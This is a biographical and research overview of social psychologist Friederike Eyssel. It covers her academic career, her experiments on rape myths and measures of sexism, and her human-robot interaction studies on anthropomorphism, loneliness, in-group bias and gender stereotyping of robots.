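# Friederike Eyssel: career and research in social psychology and human-robot interaction

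## Education, academic posts and offices

Friederike Eyssel is a social psychologist and professor of Applied Social Psychology and Gender Research at Bielefeld University in Germany. She first studied sexual violence, sexism and prejudice, and later used the same experimental methods to study how people judge robots. Her laboratory is at the university's Centre for Cognitive Interaction Technology (CITEC). Bielefeld University lists 231 publications under her name, including journal articles, posters and conference talks. One is the textbook *Human-Robot Interaction* (2020), which she wrote with Christoph Bartneck, Tony Belpaeme, Takayuki Kanda, Merel Keijsers and Selma Šabanović.

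### Basic terms

Human-robot interaction (HRI) is the study of how people perceive, use and respond to robots. Eyssel's work in the field mostly concerns social robots, which are built to communicate with people through speech, facial expression, gesture or similar cues. One example is a talking robot head that smiles at its user.

Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits, feelings or a mind to something that is not human, as when someone says a robot vacuum cleaner is sulking. Dehumanization is the reverse, in which people deny others traits or feelings that they consider essentially human. Psychologists often study dehumanization between groups. They call the group a person counts as their own the in-group, and a group the person counts as other an out-group. Who belongs to each depends on the situation. A Bielefeld student may see students from Münster as an out-group at a football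 match but as part of the in-group in a discussion of tuition fees.

In the CV on her Bielefeld University page, *Prof.'in Dr. Friederike A. Eyssel*, Eyssel writes that her postdoctoral years made her curious why people deny human traits to other humans (dehumanization). At the same time, she writes, she wanted to understand why people attribute such traits to nonhuman things (anthropomorphism).

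### Studies and doctorate

Eyssel studied psychology and psychopathology at Brandeis University in Waltham, Massachusetts, and at Heidelberg, according to *Personalia* (2016), a notice of new professors in gender research. She earned her master's degree in psychology at Heidelberg in 2004 and her doctorate at Bielefeld in 2007. Both years come from *Friederike Eyssel*, a profile by the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society.

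Eyssel received her doctorate in 2007, but the criminology catalogue KrimDok lists her dissertation under 2006 in its authority record *Eyssel, Friederike*. The dissertation is titled *Beleuchtung unterschiedlicher Facetten von sexueller Gewalt*, roughly "Shedding light on different facets of sexual violence". The dates probably differ because months often pass in Germany between submitting a thesis and receiving the doctorate.

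She was teaching before she had the degree. The course list on her Bielefeld University staff page, *Prof. Dr. Friederike Eyssel*, starts with a seminar on classic studies in social psychology in summer 2005. She taught a seminar on sexism a year later, and one on stigma and discrimination from the perspective of those affected in winter 2008/09.

After her doctorate, Eyssel held a scholarship as an associated postdoc in a graduate school on "Group-focused Enmity" funded by the German Research Foundation (DFG). The phrase translates *Gruppenbezogene Menschenfeindlichkeit*, a German research term for hostility towards people because of their actual or perceived group membership. She gives no years for the scholarship, but it most likely preceded her first professorship in 2009. Bielefeld University also lists her as head of two DFG projects on sexual violence, one from December 2006 to November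 2008 and the other from July 2007 to June 2009.

### CITEC and the junior professorship

Eyssel became a junior professor at CITEC in 2009, according to the German version of her CV, Bielefeld University's *Prof. Dr. Friederike A. Eyssel*. A junior professorship is a fixed-term German post for researchers who do not yet hold a permanent chair. Hers, which she calls an assistant professorship in English, was titled "Gender & Emotion in Cognitive Interaction Technology". She says the post let her establish her own research profile, and describes herself as one of the pioneers of studying social robots with the experimental methods of social psychology.

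CITEC was two years old at the time. It was created through the Excellence Initiative, a programme in which the German federal and state governments paid for selected research projects at universities. According to Bielefeld University's *Bielefeld becomes excellent*, the university learned on 19 October 2007 that two of its proposals had succeeded, one for a graduate school in history and sociology and one for CITEC as a "Cluster of Excellence", the programme's name for a large research centre that spans several disciplines.

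The computer scientists, psychologists, linguists and biologists in the cluster wanted to make complicated machines as easy to deal with as another person. DFG's *EXC 277*, the funder's record of the project, names Helge Ritter as spokesperson and sets out four areas of research:

- "Motion Intelligence" was about robots that can move smoothly while they help people in ordinary, unprepared surroundings.
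- "Attentive Systems" dealt with machines that pick out what is important, ignore the rest and share attention with a human.
- "Situated Communication" joined language, perception and action, so that people and machines could work together efficiently.
- "Memory and Learning" concerned the kind of memory a machine needs in order to connect what it perceives with what it knows.

CITEC stated the ambition more simply: future machines should adapt to people, where until then people had adapted to machines.

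None of the four areas covers what people think of a robot, such as whether they see it as male or female, friendly or threatening. The plan did include methods for evaluating the new systems, and a social psychologist perhaps fitted in most easily there. An engineer can measure whether a robot arm reaches a cup, but whether someone trusts the robot is a question about the person. Social psychologists had been running experiments on such questions for decades, though they studied how people respond to other people rather than to robots.

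According to CITEC's *History*, the cluster won a second round of funding, moved into a new building, hosted the ACM/IEEE International Conference on Human-Robot Interaction (the field's main conference) and celebrated its tenth anniversary on 9 March 2018. Its Excellence funding ran until 2019. Since 2020 CITEC has been a central academic institute of Bielefeld University, so its existence no longer depends on a national competition. This is why Eyssel writes of her junior professorship at the "former" centre of excellence, although she still works there.

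Some time after the change of status, Philipp Cimiano became speaker and Stefan Kopp co-speaker, taking over from Ritter and Britta Wrede. CITEC also replaced its original four research areas with five new ones under the heading "Human-Aware Cognitive Systems in Open Worlds". Two of these, "Socially Intelligent Agents" and "Trustworthy and Sustainable AI", are closer to Eyssel's subject than any of the original four.

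### Stand-in professorships and Abu Dhabi

While she was a junior professor, Eyssel spent much of her time at other universities, and between 2010 and 2013 she was a stand-in professor at three of them. A stand-in professor (in German, *Vertretungsprofessorin*) takes over the work of a chair that is vacant or whose holder is away, usually for one or two semesters at a time. These posts and the later one in Abu Dhabi are listed in her English CV as "visiting professorships". That term slightly understates the German posts, because a stand-in does the chair's regular teaching and is not a guest. The courses below are selected from the list on her Bielefeld University staff page.

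| Semester | University and post | Some of the courses she taught |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2010 | Münster, stand-in professor | Introduction to social psychology; social cognition |
| Summer 2011 | TU Dortmund, stand-in professor | Introduction to social psychology; "Of humans and robots: dehumanization and anthropomorphism" |
| Winter 2011/12 | Cologne, stand-in professor | Principles of social cognition; social cognition and intergroup processes |
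| Summer 2012 | Cologne, stand-in professor | The psychology of happiness; scientific communication |
| Winter 2012/13 | TU Dortmund, stand-in professor | Social psychology I; the psychology of happiness |
| Winter 2014/15 | New York University Abu Dhabi, visiting assistant professor | Social psychology |
| Summer 2015 | New York University Abu Dhabi, visiting assistant professor | Research methods |
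| Winter 2015/16 | New York University Abu Dhabi, visiting assistant professor | Research methods |

Most of this teaching is standard for a psychology degree. The exception is a seminar she taught in Dortmund in 2011, two years into her CITEC post, which covered dehumanization and anthropomorphism as a single topic. Eyssel writes that the years of moving around broadened her teaching and helped her qualify for a permanent post at Bielefeld.

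She went to Abu Dhabi in autumn 2014 and was still teaching there when her permanent professorship at Bielefeld began in the winter semester of 2015/16. According to *Personalia*, she returned to Bielefeld in January 2016. For that one semester, the course list therefore includes courses at both universities: research methods in Abu Dhabi, and two block seminars at Bielefeld, one on positive psychology and one on the psychology of prejudice. A block seminar fits a semester's sessions into a few days, which would have suited someone who arrived halfway through the term.

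### The Bielefeld professorship

The 2016 appointment notice called the chair "Gender and Emotion in Cognitive Interaction", almost the same title as the junior professorship. Eyssel now gives her title since 2015 as professor of Applied Social Psychology and Gender Research. The name probably changed early, because a Bielefeld University advertisement for a job in her group, with a deadline of 17 May 2018, already included "Angewandte Sozialpsychologie" (applied social psychology) in the postal address for applications.

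The new title is more accurate because it covers both her research on sexual violence and her work on robots. The old title, "Gender and Emotion in Cognitive Interaction", described a specialism within a technology cluster and left no obvious room for the research on sexual violence. The group's page, Bielefeld University's *AE 15*, lists the same two areas of work: human-machine interaction, and gender stereotypes, sexism, sexual objectification and sexual harassment.

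Eyssel's group is numbered AE 15 within the Department of Psychology, which belongs to the Faculty of Psychology and Sports Science. She is a psychology professor and teaches the department's students, giving lectures on social judgment and on group processes as well as a seminar on social robotics. Her office is in the CITEC research building, where the engineers who build the robots also work, on a different street from the psychology department's courses. CITEC brings together groups from several faculties, and each group remains part of its own department.

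### Offices and prizes

Eyssel also sits on the Faculty of Technology's steering committee for the doctoral programme in Intelligent Systems. Bielefeld University lists her as one of the professors' representatives, though she belongs to a different faculty.

Eyssel co-edited the proceedings of the 2017 International Conference on Social Robotics, held in Tsukuba, Japan, from 22 to 24 November. Her co-editors were Abderrahmane Kheddar, Eiichi Yoshida, Shuzhi Sam Ge, Kenji Suzuki, John-John Cabibihan and Hongsheng He. The volume includes a paper on robot body shape and gender that she wrote with Jasmin Bernotat and Janik Sachse.

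She was Accessibility Co-Chair for the 2024 HRI conference in Boulder, Colorado. Her group reported this on its Bielefeld University blog, in *Neuigkeiten Februar/März 2024* (2024), along with a trip to Japan that March. On 14 March she gave the keynote on social relationships between humans and robots at a Tokyo workshop that the DFG organised with the German Centre for Research and Innovation there. She also spoke at the University of Tokyo and the Tokyo Institute of Technology, and visited the Honda Research Institute, a partner of CITEC. In February she had given a mentoring lecture in Switzerland titled "LifeHacks in Academia".

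Bielefeld University gave Eyssel two prizes in 2021. She received the 25th Karl Peter Grotemeyer Prize, for teaching. A society of the university's supporters endowed the prize in 1996, and it is now worth 3,000 euros, according to Bielefeld University's *A great teaching honour*. She also received the university's equality prize, for her sustained work on gender equality. The university also gave the equality prize to the organisers of a programme of women's seminars, and presented it at the annual reception.

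In 2022 she received the Distinguished Lecturer Award of the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society. Event organisers can request Distinguished Lecturers as speakers through the society, and IEEE RAS's *Distinguished Lecturers* has abstracts of the two talks Eyssel offers. In one she argues that people who seem neutral about robots are often ambivalent, holding strong positive and strong negative views of them at once. The other is about diversity and bias, and how people apply categories such as gender and ethnicity to machines.

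## Research on sexual violence, sexism and dehumanization

Eyssel's dissertation covers what purpose rape myths serve for the people who accept them, and how to measure sexist behaviour and a man's inclination to rape. Her main collaborator on all three subjects was Gerd Bohner, a social psychologist at Bielefeld who had been running experiments on rape myths since the 1990s. Bielefeld University's publication list includes joint papers by the two from 2005 to 2017.

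### Rape myths and what they do

Rape myth acceptance is agreement with false beliefs that deny, play down or justify sexual violence. Researchers measure it with questionnaires in which people rate their agreement with a series of statements. Most of the statements blame the victim (women provoke rape by how they look or behave), excuse the perpetrator (men cannot control their urges) or deny the violence (women invent accusations to get back at men).

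Psychologists disagree about whether a rape myth has to be false. In *The Acceptance of Modern Myths About Sexual Aggression (AMMSA) Scale*, Gerger, Kley and colleagues (2007) use a definition by Bohner that covers any belief about rape that serves to deny, downplay or justify men's sexual violence against women, whether or not the belief can be shown to be false. They argue that nobody can disprove the claim that many women secretly want to be raped, and that the statement that a woman should be responsible for preventing her own rape is a demand rather than a claim of fact.

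Bohner argues that rape myths serve different functions for women and men. A woman who believes that rape happens only to women who behave "inappropriately" can believe she is not at risk. In several experiments, women who rejected the myths reported lower self-esteem and worse mood after researchers confronted them with the subject of rape, while women who accepted the myths showed little change. For men, the myths serve to excuse their own aggressive tendencies. The myths also affect how people judge a case, and those who strongly accept them hold the victim more responsible and the perpetrator less.

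### Testing whether the myths influence men

The claim about men is hard to test because no ethical experiment can have rape as its outcome, so researchers ask men how inclined they are to rape. In 1981 the psychologist Neil Malamuth asked men how likely they would be to rape if they were sure they would not be punished. Their answers correlated strongly with rape myth acceptance (r = .60, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Gerger and colleagues report that the average correlation across 11 such studies was only .26.

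Bohner's group replaced the direct question with short stories. Each describes a man who forces sex on a woman he knows, without using the word "rape". The respondent says whether he would have done the same and how much he would have enjoyed getting his way, and the researchers average his answers across the stories.

A correlation between the two measures cannot show whether the myths make men more inclined to rape, or whether men who are already inclined adopt the myths as an excuse. To distinguish these explanations, Bohner varied the order of the questionnaires, a method he first tried in 1998. Filling in the myth questionnaire brings a man's beliefs about rape to mind. If those beliefs influence his inclination, his answers to the stories should then follow them more closely, so the correlation should be higher when the myths come first. If the inclination shapes the beliefs, it should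 be higher when the stories come first. If neither causes the other, and both come from a general hostility to women, for example, the order should make no difference.

Eyssel and Frank Siebler joined Bohner and Christopher Jarvis to repeat the test with 107 men in *The causal impact of rape myth acceptance on men's rape proclivity* (2005). They again found a higher correlation between rape myth acceptance and rape proclivity when the myth questionnaire came first. The correlation was also higher among men who had previously engaged in sexual coercion. In a second study, with 148 men, the coercive men responded faster to the myth statements. The researchers concluded that the questionnaire temporarily brings rape myths to mind, but that coercive men have them readily in mind all the time.

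The order effect is better evidence than the comparison of coercive and noncoercive men, because the researchers controlled the order. A wish to give consistent answers would not explain it, since that should raise the correlation in either order. But the experiment changed only how fresh the beliefs were in the men's minds, not the beliefs themselves. The comparison cannot show the direction of causation. Some men may have used coercion because they believed the myths, and others may have adopted the myths afterwards to excuse what they had done.

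### Norm or anchor

*Using social norms to reduce men's rape proclivity* (Bohner, Pina and colleagues, 2010) describes two experiments from 2006 that tested whether men are influenced by what they think other men believe. The researchers gave male students invented figures for how strongly other students agreed with rape myths. Students who saw high figures later reported a greater inclination to rape than students who saw low ones.

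The obvious explanation is that men follow a social norm, based on what they think is normal among their peers. But numbers can also sway people without any norm, through an effect called anchoring. Someone who first considers whether a river is longer or shorter than 5,000 kilometres will usually guess a greater length than someone who starts from 500.

In *Perceived Rape Myth Acceptance of Others Predicts Rape Proclivity*, Eyssel, Bohner and Siebler (2006) tested whether information about other people's rape myth acceptance influences men as a social norm or as an anchor for their judgments. 117 men reported their own rape myth acceptance. Some then read other people's supposed answers, which were either low or high. The rest saw a low or high value, presented as arbitrary, and estimated whether other people's answers lay above or below it. All later reported their inclination to rape.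 This inclination differed significantly between men shown low and high figures, whether the figures were presented as a norm or as an anchor.

So a number can shift men's answers even when nobody presents it as a fact about other men. A perceived norm may still have influenced them, because the anchor question was about other people's beliefs and some men may have taken the "arbitrary" value as a hint. The study could also easily have missed a modest difference between the two formats, since it had only about 30 men per condition if the groups were equal in size.

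Which explanation is right may not matter much for prevention, as long as the effect lasts. Bohner later studied the effect with Afroditi Pina, Tendayi Viki and Siebler in two experiments with 294 male students. The men's inclination dropped most when they learned that an out-group they had expected to accept rape myths in fact rejected those myths. Eyssel worked on prevention more directly when she, Melina Kreft, Bohner and S. Tzitzikos evaluated a theatre project against sexual aggression among teenagers.

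### Getting past guarded answers

All of these studies depend on honest answers, and there are signs that people don't always give them. On one widely used rape myth scale, which runs from 1 to 7, female students averaged 2.1 and male students 2.7. Gerger and colleagues doubted that the myths had become so rare. They thought that people had learned the acceptable answers to blunt statements, and that the myths had become subtler. Their 30-item scale uses milder statements, such as the claim that alcohol is often to blame when a man rapes a woman. In four studies with a total of 1,279 people, it produced higher averages than a traditional scale, though people can still tell what a statement about rape and alcohol is meant to measure.

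Eyssel began working on less obvious measures of sexism early in her career. In 2006 she and Bohner presented first results from an instrument based on reaction times. In *The rating of sexist humor under time pressure*, Eyssel and Bohner (2007) proposed that hurried ratings of sexist jokes can indicate spontaneous sexist attitudes. People with time to think can notice that a joke is sexist and lower their rating, so hurried ratings are closer to a first reaction. They also gave conference talks that year on ratings with and without time pressure.

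There was already some evidence that jokes could help measure sexism. In *Individual Differences in Reactions to Sexist Humor*, Thomas and Esses (2004) had 81 men rate jokes that disparaged women and jokes that disparaged men. Hostile sexism, meaning open antagonism towards women, was especially closely linked to the men's reactions. Using jokes also brings the measurement closer to behaviour, since enjoying a sexist joke or passing it on is itself a minor sexist act. However, ratings depend partly on how good the joke is, even under time pressure.

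In *Schematic influences of rape myth acceptance on visual information processing*, Süssenbach, Bohner and Eyssel (2012) gave 60 students a short text about a rape case. The students then looked at what they took to be a police photograph of the plaintiff's living room, where the rape had allegedly happened, while a device recorded their eye movements, which are harder to control than ratings. The photograph contained two things that a believer in rape myths might hold against the woman: a wine bottle with glasses, which fitted the story, and a poster of a naked man, which was unexpected.

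Students who scored higher on rape myth acceptance looked at the wine sooner, but for less time. The researchers suggest that these students were looking for such a detail and needed little time to take it in because it fitted what they already believed. Their first look at the poster lasted longer. These differences in gaze helped explain the link between the students' beliefs and their verdicts.

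In a second study, with 30 participants, the researchers used invented figures about other people's views to raise or lower rape myth acceptance. Süssenbach (2011) reports in *Schematic effects of rape myth acceptance*, a dissertation that Bohner and Eyssel examined, that this changed how participants looked at the wine but not how they looked at the poster. The result suggests that the beliefs themselves, and not some related trait, directed the gaze, though 30 people is a small sample for that conclusion. Gaze is hard to fake, but the first study still relied on a questionnaire to identify who believed the myths.

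Süssenbach, Eyssel and colleagues (2017) later supported the general idea with a simpler method. In *Looking for Blame*, they let 90 people choose which information about a rape case to see. The higher participants' rape myth acceptance, the more they preferred information about the woman over information about the defendant.

### Stated inclination and actual conduct

The main objection to this research is that questionnaires and scenarios do not measure what people do. A man may report an inclination to rape without ever acting on it, or deny one despite having raped someone.

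Eyssel, Bohner, Philipp Süssenbach and Paul Schreiber addressed part of this problem in 2009 with a new set of scenarios covering sexual aggression more generally. They gave it to 100 male students along with several questionnaires. The scores correlated highly with scores on an older scenario measure, but were higher on average and less bunched at the bottom of the scale. They also rose with rape myth acceptance, hostile sexism and the men's own reports of past sexual aggression, and were unrelated to the tendency to give socially desirable answers. A second study with 60 participants provided further support for the new scenarios.

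These results are good evidence that the scenarios measure what they are supposed to measure, and that men do not score low merely because they want to look good. The link with past aggression is the most important result. Bohner and colleagues describe it as medium-sized in their 2010 paper, and the link with men's own predictions of future coercion as moderate to high. But both measures in each comparison were self-reports. Someone who is frank about his inclination is probably also frank about his past, and that alone would produce some correlation. The validation cannot show whether a high scorer is more likely to assault someone later. To find out, researchers would have to follow men over time and use evidence of their conduct other than self-reports.

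Studies of convicted men have also had mixed results. Some found that rapists accept rape myths more than other men do, and others found no difference. Süssenbach's dissertation found that whether people's rape myth scores affected their thoughts and behaviour depended on how sure and free of mixed feelings they had been when they filled in the scale. Two men with the same score may therefore differ a good deal in what they are prepared to do.

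### From dehumanization to anthropomorphism

Süssenbach also analysed a representative sample of German residents and concluded that rape myth acceptance belongs to a wider pattern of hostility that includes xenophobia and antisemitism. This pattern is close to the subject of the graduate school on group-focused enmity, where Eyssel held her postdoctoral scholarship and turned her attention towards dehumanization.

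Much of the research on dehumanization concerns a subtle form called infrahumanization. Psychologists distinguish emotions that people share with animals, such as fear and pleasure, from emotions they regard as uniquely human, such as guilt and hope. In the standard account, people infrahumanize an out-group when they ascribe fewer uniquely human emotions to it than to their own group. This should apply to unpleasant emotions as much as pleasant ones, because the theory is about seeing others as less human, not liking them less.

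Such a measure might also solve the problem of guarded answers. Few respondents know that guilt counts as more human than fear, so they should find it hard to give the "right" answer. In *How to be good (or bad)*, published in *Group Processes and Intergroup Relations* in 2012, Eyssel and Ribas (2011) examined whether people can nevertheless fake infrahumanization to appear less or more prejudiced than they are, and compared it with openly expressed prejudice. They studied prejudice against Sinti and Roma.

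Researchers have since disagreed about whether infrahumanization is distinct from a preference for one's own group. Bunce et al., in *To what extent is research on infrahumanization confounded by intergroup preference*, ask whether the measures partly capture that preference. If they do, faking should be easier than the theory implies, because anyone can tell that kind answers about a group look better than unkind ones. Vaes, in *Dehumanization after all*, defends the distinction for measures that use character traits instead of emotions.

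Eyssel traces her interest in both dehumanization and anthropomorphism to her postdoctoral years, and she soon connected the two in her talks. In 2008, at a meeting on dehumanization in Poland, she presented work with Alexandra Cislak, Thomas Denson and Flavia Albarello on "psychological closeness". In 2009 she gave a talk in Florida on the role of psychological closeness in anthropomorphism. That year she also presented her first work on robots, a collaboration with Frank Hegel on gender stereotypes.

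Eyssel continued to study dehumanization together with how people come to see robots as human. In 2013 she and Birte Schiffhauer presented a poster on reducing dehumanization by making people think about loneliness. That year she and Natalia Reich also published a paper on whether loneliness makes people see a robot as more human.

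## Experiments on why people see robots as human, male or female

The idea that loneliness makes machines seem more human comes from a theory that the psychologists Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo published in *Psychological Review* in 2007. They wanted to explain why people anthropomorphize some things more than others, such as why someone might plead with a laptop but not with a toaster.

They proposed three causes. The first is that people know more about humans than about any other kind of agent, so they fall back on that knowledge when they meet something unfamiliar, especially if it reminds them of a person. The second is the wish to understand and predict events, which psychologists call effectance motivation. Someone who cannot tell why a computer keeps crashing may explain it by deciding that the computer is in a bad mood. The third is the wish for company, or sociality motivation, which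 may lead people without enough human contact to look for it in pets, gods or gadgets.

Epley and colleagues thought the theory could also help explain dehumanization, which Eyssel had studied earlier. She and her colleagues tested each of the three causes with robots.

### Voice, unpredictability and loneliness

Several of these experiments used Flobi, a robot head with a childlike, cartoonish face. A Bielefeld team built it, and Frank Hegel, who helped design it, described the design in a 2010 paper with Eyssel and Britta Wrede. Flobi has exchangeable parts, so a researcher can swap its hair or lips without changing the rest of the face. If people judge two otherwise identical heads differently, the swapped parts are the likely reason.

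*Activating elicited agent knowledge* (Eyssel, Kuchenbrandt and colleagues, 2012) tested the role of knowledge by giving a robot a voice that was either male or female, and either human-like or robot-like. A human-like voice should bring knowledge about humans to mind and so make the robot seem more human. The voice affected how people judged the robot, but the effect depended a good deal on whether the listener was a man or a woman. Eyssel wrote the paper with Hegel, Laura de Ruiter and Dieta Kuchenbrandt, a collaborator on many of the early robot experiments.

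This fits the theory if people draw mostly on knowledge of themselves, since a voice like their own would then be the strongest reminder of that knowledge. The same idea appears in the title of another of Eyssel's papers from 2012, "If you sound like me, you must be more human", listed in Exaly's *friederike eyssel publications by year*.

In 2011, Eyssel, Kuchenbrandt and Simon Bobinger tested whether wanting to predict a robot's behaviour leads people to see it as more human. They varied whether people expected to interact with the robot and whether its behaviour was predictable. People who expected to meet an unpredictable robot saw it as more human and were more accepting of it.

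The experiment tests motivation because participants expected to meet the robot. An unpredictable robot may seem livelier to anybody, but only someone who is about to deal with it has much need to predict what it will do. The higher acceptance is more surprising, since people usually consider unpredictability a fault in a machine. However, participants had not yet dealt with the robot, and they might feel differently after living for a week with one that often ignores their requests.

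Eyssel and Reich (2013), in *Loneliness makes the heart grow fonder (of robots)*, tested whether wanting company leads people to see a robot as more human. They made some participants feel lonely and then had them judge the robot Flobi. These participants anthropomorphized Flobi more than a control group did. Because the researchers induced the loneliness, the result is evidence that loneliness increases anthropomorphism, but it comes from a single experiment in a two-page conference paper.

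Research on other objects, such as an alarm clock that moves away from the sleeper, supports the idea. In a sample of 178 people, the lonelier ones were more inclined to attribute human traits to nonhuman things. Reminding people of a close, supportive relationship reduced this tendency.

Later results with robots are mixed. *Social Robots As Companions for Lonely Hearts* (2023) cites several findings that agree with Eyssel and Reich's, and one opposite finding, that people who were lonely by disposition anthropomorphized a human-like social robot less and were less willing to accept it. Hedrih (2023), in *Social connectedness amplifies the tendency to attribute human traits to robots*, describes three studies from China in which people who felt more connected to others were more likely to see robots as having human traits.

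Temporary and long-term loneliness may have different effects. Someone who feels lonely for ten minutes in a laboratory may seek connection with whatever is there, while someone who has been lonely for years may have learned to expect little from any encounter, including one with a robot. This difference could reconcile Eyssel and Reich's result with the one on lonely dispositions, but it is less clear that it explains the Chinese studies, where feeling connected increased anthropomorphism. The evidence that lonely people will take to companion robots is therefore weaker than the 2013 experiment alone would suggest.

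### Armin and Arman

Eyssel and Kuchenbrandt extended Eyssel's research on dehumanization to robots by testing whether people also see an out-group robot as less human. Jarrett (2012) describes the experiment in *Robot prejudice*.

Seventy-eight German students saw the same picture of a robot and believed they were helping researchers improve a prototype. Half read that the robot was called Armin, a typical German first name, and that it came from Germany. The other half read that it was called Arman, which the researchers used as a typical Turkish name, and that a Turkish university had developed it. People of Turkish origin are the largest minority in Germany.

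The students who judged Armin rated it as warmer and better designed, and saw it as having more of a mind. They also felt closer to it and were more willing to live with it. In *Social categorization of social robots* (2012), Eyssel and Kuchenbrandt emphasise that the students anthropomorphized the in-group robot more, as well as liking it better.

The robot looked the same to everyone, so the difference must come from its name and place of origin. But a student who thinks German engineering is good will expect a better design from a German robot, whatever he feels about Turks. That expectation explains the design ratings more easily than the ratings of warmth and mind, though a good overall impression can raise every rating on a questionnaire. Infrahumanization research also has difficulty separating "more human" from "better".

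Jarrett regrets that the researchers did not measure the students' prejudice against Turkish people. Without that measure, it is unclear whether the effect came from a prejudiced minority or from nearly all the students.

Kuchenbrandt, Eyssel and colleagues (2011), in *Minimal group*, avoided the problem of national reputations by using minimal groups, to which researchers assign people arbitrarily, so membership gave no information about who built the robot or how well. The 45 participants judged the small humanoid robot NAO as a member either of their own group or of another. NAO again seemed more human to those who shared a group with it. This makes it harder to attribute the Armin result to faith in German engineering, though 45 is a small sample.

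Based on the Armin study, Eyssel and Kuchenbrandt suggested that a company selling the same robot in several countries might give it a brand name that marks it as a member of the local in-group. This would probably help sales, but by catering to the bias that the experiment had exposed.

Eyssel later studied race with Christoph Bartneck and others. In *Robots and racism* (2018), they asked people to decide in a split second whether to shoot figures that were armed or unarmed. They found that a bias against Black people extended to robots that the researchers had made to look Black. The study does not show how people react to an ordinary machine that happens to be black.

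### Long hair and straight lips

Eyssel published her best-known experiment on robot gender with Hegel in 2012 as *(S)he's Got the Look*. According to its abstract, quoted in Mind Hacks' *sexism affects robots* (2012), earlier research on gender in robots had largely ignored the face. Flobi's exchangeable parts made the face easy to study.

Eyssel and Hegel asked 60 students, 30 men and 30 women, to evaluate "modern technologies of the future", according to Pacific Standard's *Sex Stereotypes and the Single Robot*. The students looked at images of robot heads that were identical except for the hair and lips. The "female" head had longer hair and slightly curved lips, and the "male" head had shorter hair and straight lips.

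The students then rated how well 24 traits described the robot. Twelve were about agency, the capacity to assert oneself and get things done, such as "assertive" and "dominant". The other twelve were communal traits, which concern getting on with others, such as "polite" and "affectionate". The students also rated how likely they would be to use the robot for various tasks, some stereotypically male, such as guarding the house, and some stereotypically female, such as preparing meals.

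Both sets of ratings followed gender stereotypes. Participants saw the short-haired robot as more agentic and better suited to repairing technical devices and guarding a house. They saw the long-haired robot as more communal and better suited to household chores and to caring for children and elderly people. Eyssel took this as a sign of how deeply ingrained these stereotypes seem to be.

The heads had the same machinery and did not differ in any way relevant to cooking or repairs, so the ratings are hard to justify as guesses about what each robot could do. However, the students had little information besides the face, so they probably relied on it when judging whether a robot should look after a child. Hair and lips also changed together, so it is unclear whether hair alone would have been enough to affect the ratings. And if each student saw both heads, as Pacific Standard's account implies,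 the contrast may have revealed the purpose of the study.

Robots may be a good way to get past the guarded answers that were a problem in Eyssel's earlier research on sexism. A student who would never say that women belong in the kitchen may see no harm in assigning kitchen work to a robot with long hair.

Eyssel and Hegel saw two ways for designers to use the result. Designers could follow the stereotypes, on the theory that people interact more smoothly and make fewer mistakes with a robot that matches their expectations. Or they could build "counter-stereotypical machines" that challenge ideas about men's and women's work.

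The experiment doesn't show whether designers should make robots that fit gender stereotypes or robots that go against them, because it measured only first impressions. It did not test whether people make fewer mistakes with a robot that fits the stereotype, or whether a short-haired robot nanny changes anyone's mind about childcare. If stereotyped robots make housework a little easier, their owners benefit, but any harm from reinforcing the stereotype falls on women in general.

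### Body shape

Jasmin Bernotat, Eyssel and Janik Sachse changed the shape of a robot's torso rather than its face. In the paper on body shape that they presented at the 2017 social robotics conference, and in a longer article two years later, they varied the robot's shoulder width and waist-to-hip ratio, which is waist size divided by hip size and is lower on average in women than in men.

In *The (fe)male robot*, Bernotat, Eyssel and Sachse (2019) report results that only partly matched their predictions. People saw the robot with the female shape as more communal and preferred it for stereotypically female tasks. They also trusted it more, both cognitively (roughly, believing that it is reliable) and affectively (feeling comfortable with it). But they saw the two robots as equally agentic and equally suitable for stereotypically male tasks.

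Only the female half of the 2012 pattern appeared again. One possible reason is that people think of any robot as somewhat male and already suited to repairing and guarding things, so broad shoulders add little. Bernotat and colleagues also found that impressions depended on the person judging, including their gender, sexist attitudes, commitment to technology and desire to give socially acceptable answers.

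They warn of the risks of gendered robots and advise designers to choose a robot's gender deliberately, considering its effects. Their finding on trust illustrates the risk. It gives companies that want customers to trust their household robots a reason to build them with narrow waists, and people also prefer robots of that shape for housework.

Eyssel and Bernotat also studied robot body shape through an online survey in Latin America, with Trovato, Lucho and colleagues. *The Influence of Body Proportions on Perceived Gender of Robots* (2018) reports that a robot's chest-to-hip and waist-to-hip ratios both affected which gender people attributed to it and how much of a mind they thought it had.

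### When the task matters more than the gender

Other researchers have also found that people match robots to jobs by gender stereotype. *The design of neutrality* (Reina, Guidi and Parlangeli, 2026) cites a 2014 experiment in which 198 people in Singapore were more comfortable with a masculine-looking robot for security work and a feminine-looking one for cleaning.

But the effect does not always appear. In *People's Perceptions of Gendered Robots* (2021), 89 people read short descriptions of robots at work. The robot's task affected how competent it seemed and how much people trusted its abilities, regardless of its gender. In *Do Robots Need to Be Stereotyped?*, Dufour and Ehrwein Nihan (2016) studied whether a robot's technical characteristics make stereotyping stronger or weaker. This is relevant to the main doubt about the 2012 experiment, because people who can see what a robot's equipment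 is for have less need to guess its abilities from its hair.

A larger, more recent experiment produced another pattern. Grassini and Guidi (2026), working with Oronzo Parlangeli, showed 314 people an AI-generated picture of either a masculine or a feminine robot. Some also read a stereotypically masculine ("independent", "decisive") or feminine ("gentle", "kind") description of its personality. Participants then rated the robot's suitability for ten tasks from 1 to 7. Most of the tasks closely resembled Eyssel and Hegel's.

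For masculine tasks, the masculine robot scored 4.78 and the feminine robot 4.29. For feminine tasks, both scored 4.06. These results are nearly the reverse of what Bernotat and colleagues found.

| Experiment | What differed between the robots | Stereotypically male tasks | Stereotypically female tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyssel and Hegel | Hair and lips | Male robot preferred | Female robot preferred |
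| Bernotat and colleagues | Shoulders, waist and hips | No difference | Female robot preferred |
| Grassini and Guidi | Picture of the whole robot | Male robot preferred | No difference |

Grassini and Guidi offer two explanations for the missing effect on feminine tasks. First, their robots did not look very human, and Parlangeli and colleagues had earlier found that people consider a feminine robot better at feminine tasks only if it looks highly human-like. Second, repairing a bike is a concrete mechanical job, while people may have very different ideas of what it means for a robot to provide therapy. The pictures also differed in more than gender, since the feminine robot had pink accents and the two robots had different postures and facial expressions.

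The safest reading of the three experiments is that gender cues can affect which jobs people give a robot, but that nobody can yet predict which jobs. In the 2026 experiment, the effect was about half a point on a seven-point scale, and people rated both robots as only moderately suitable for any job.

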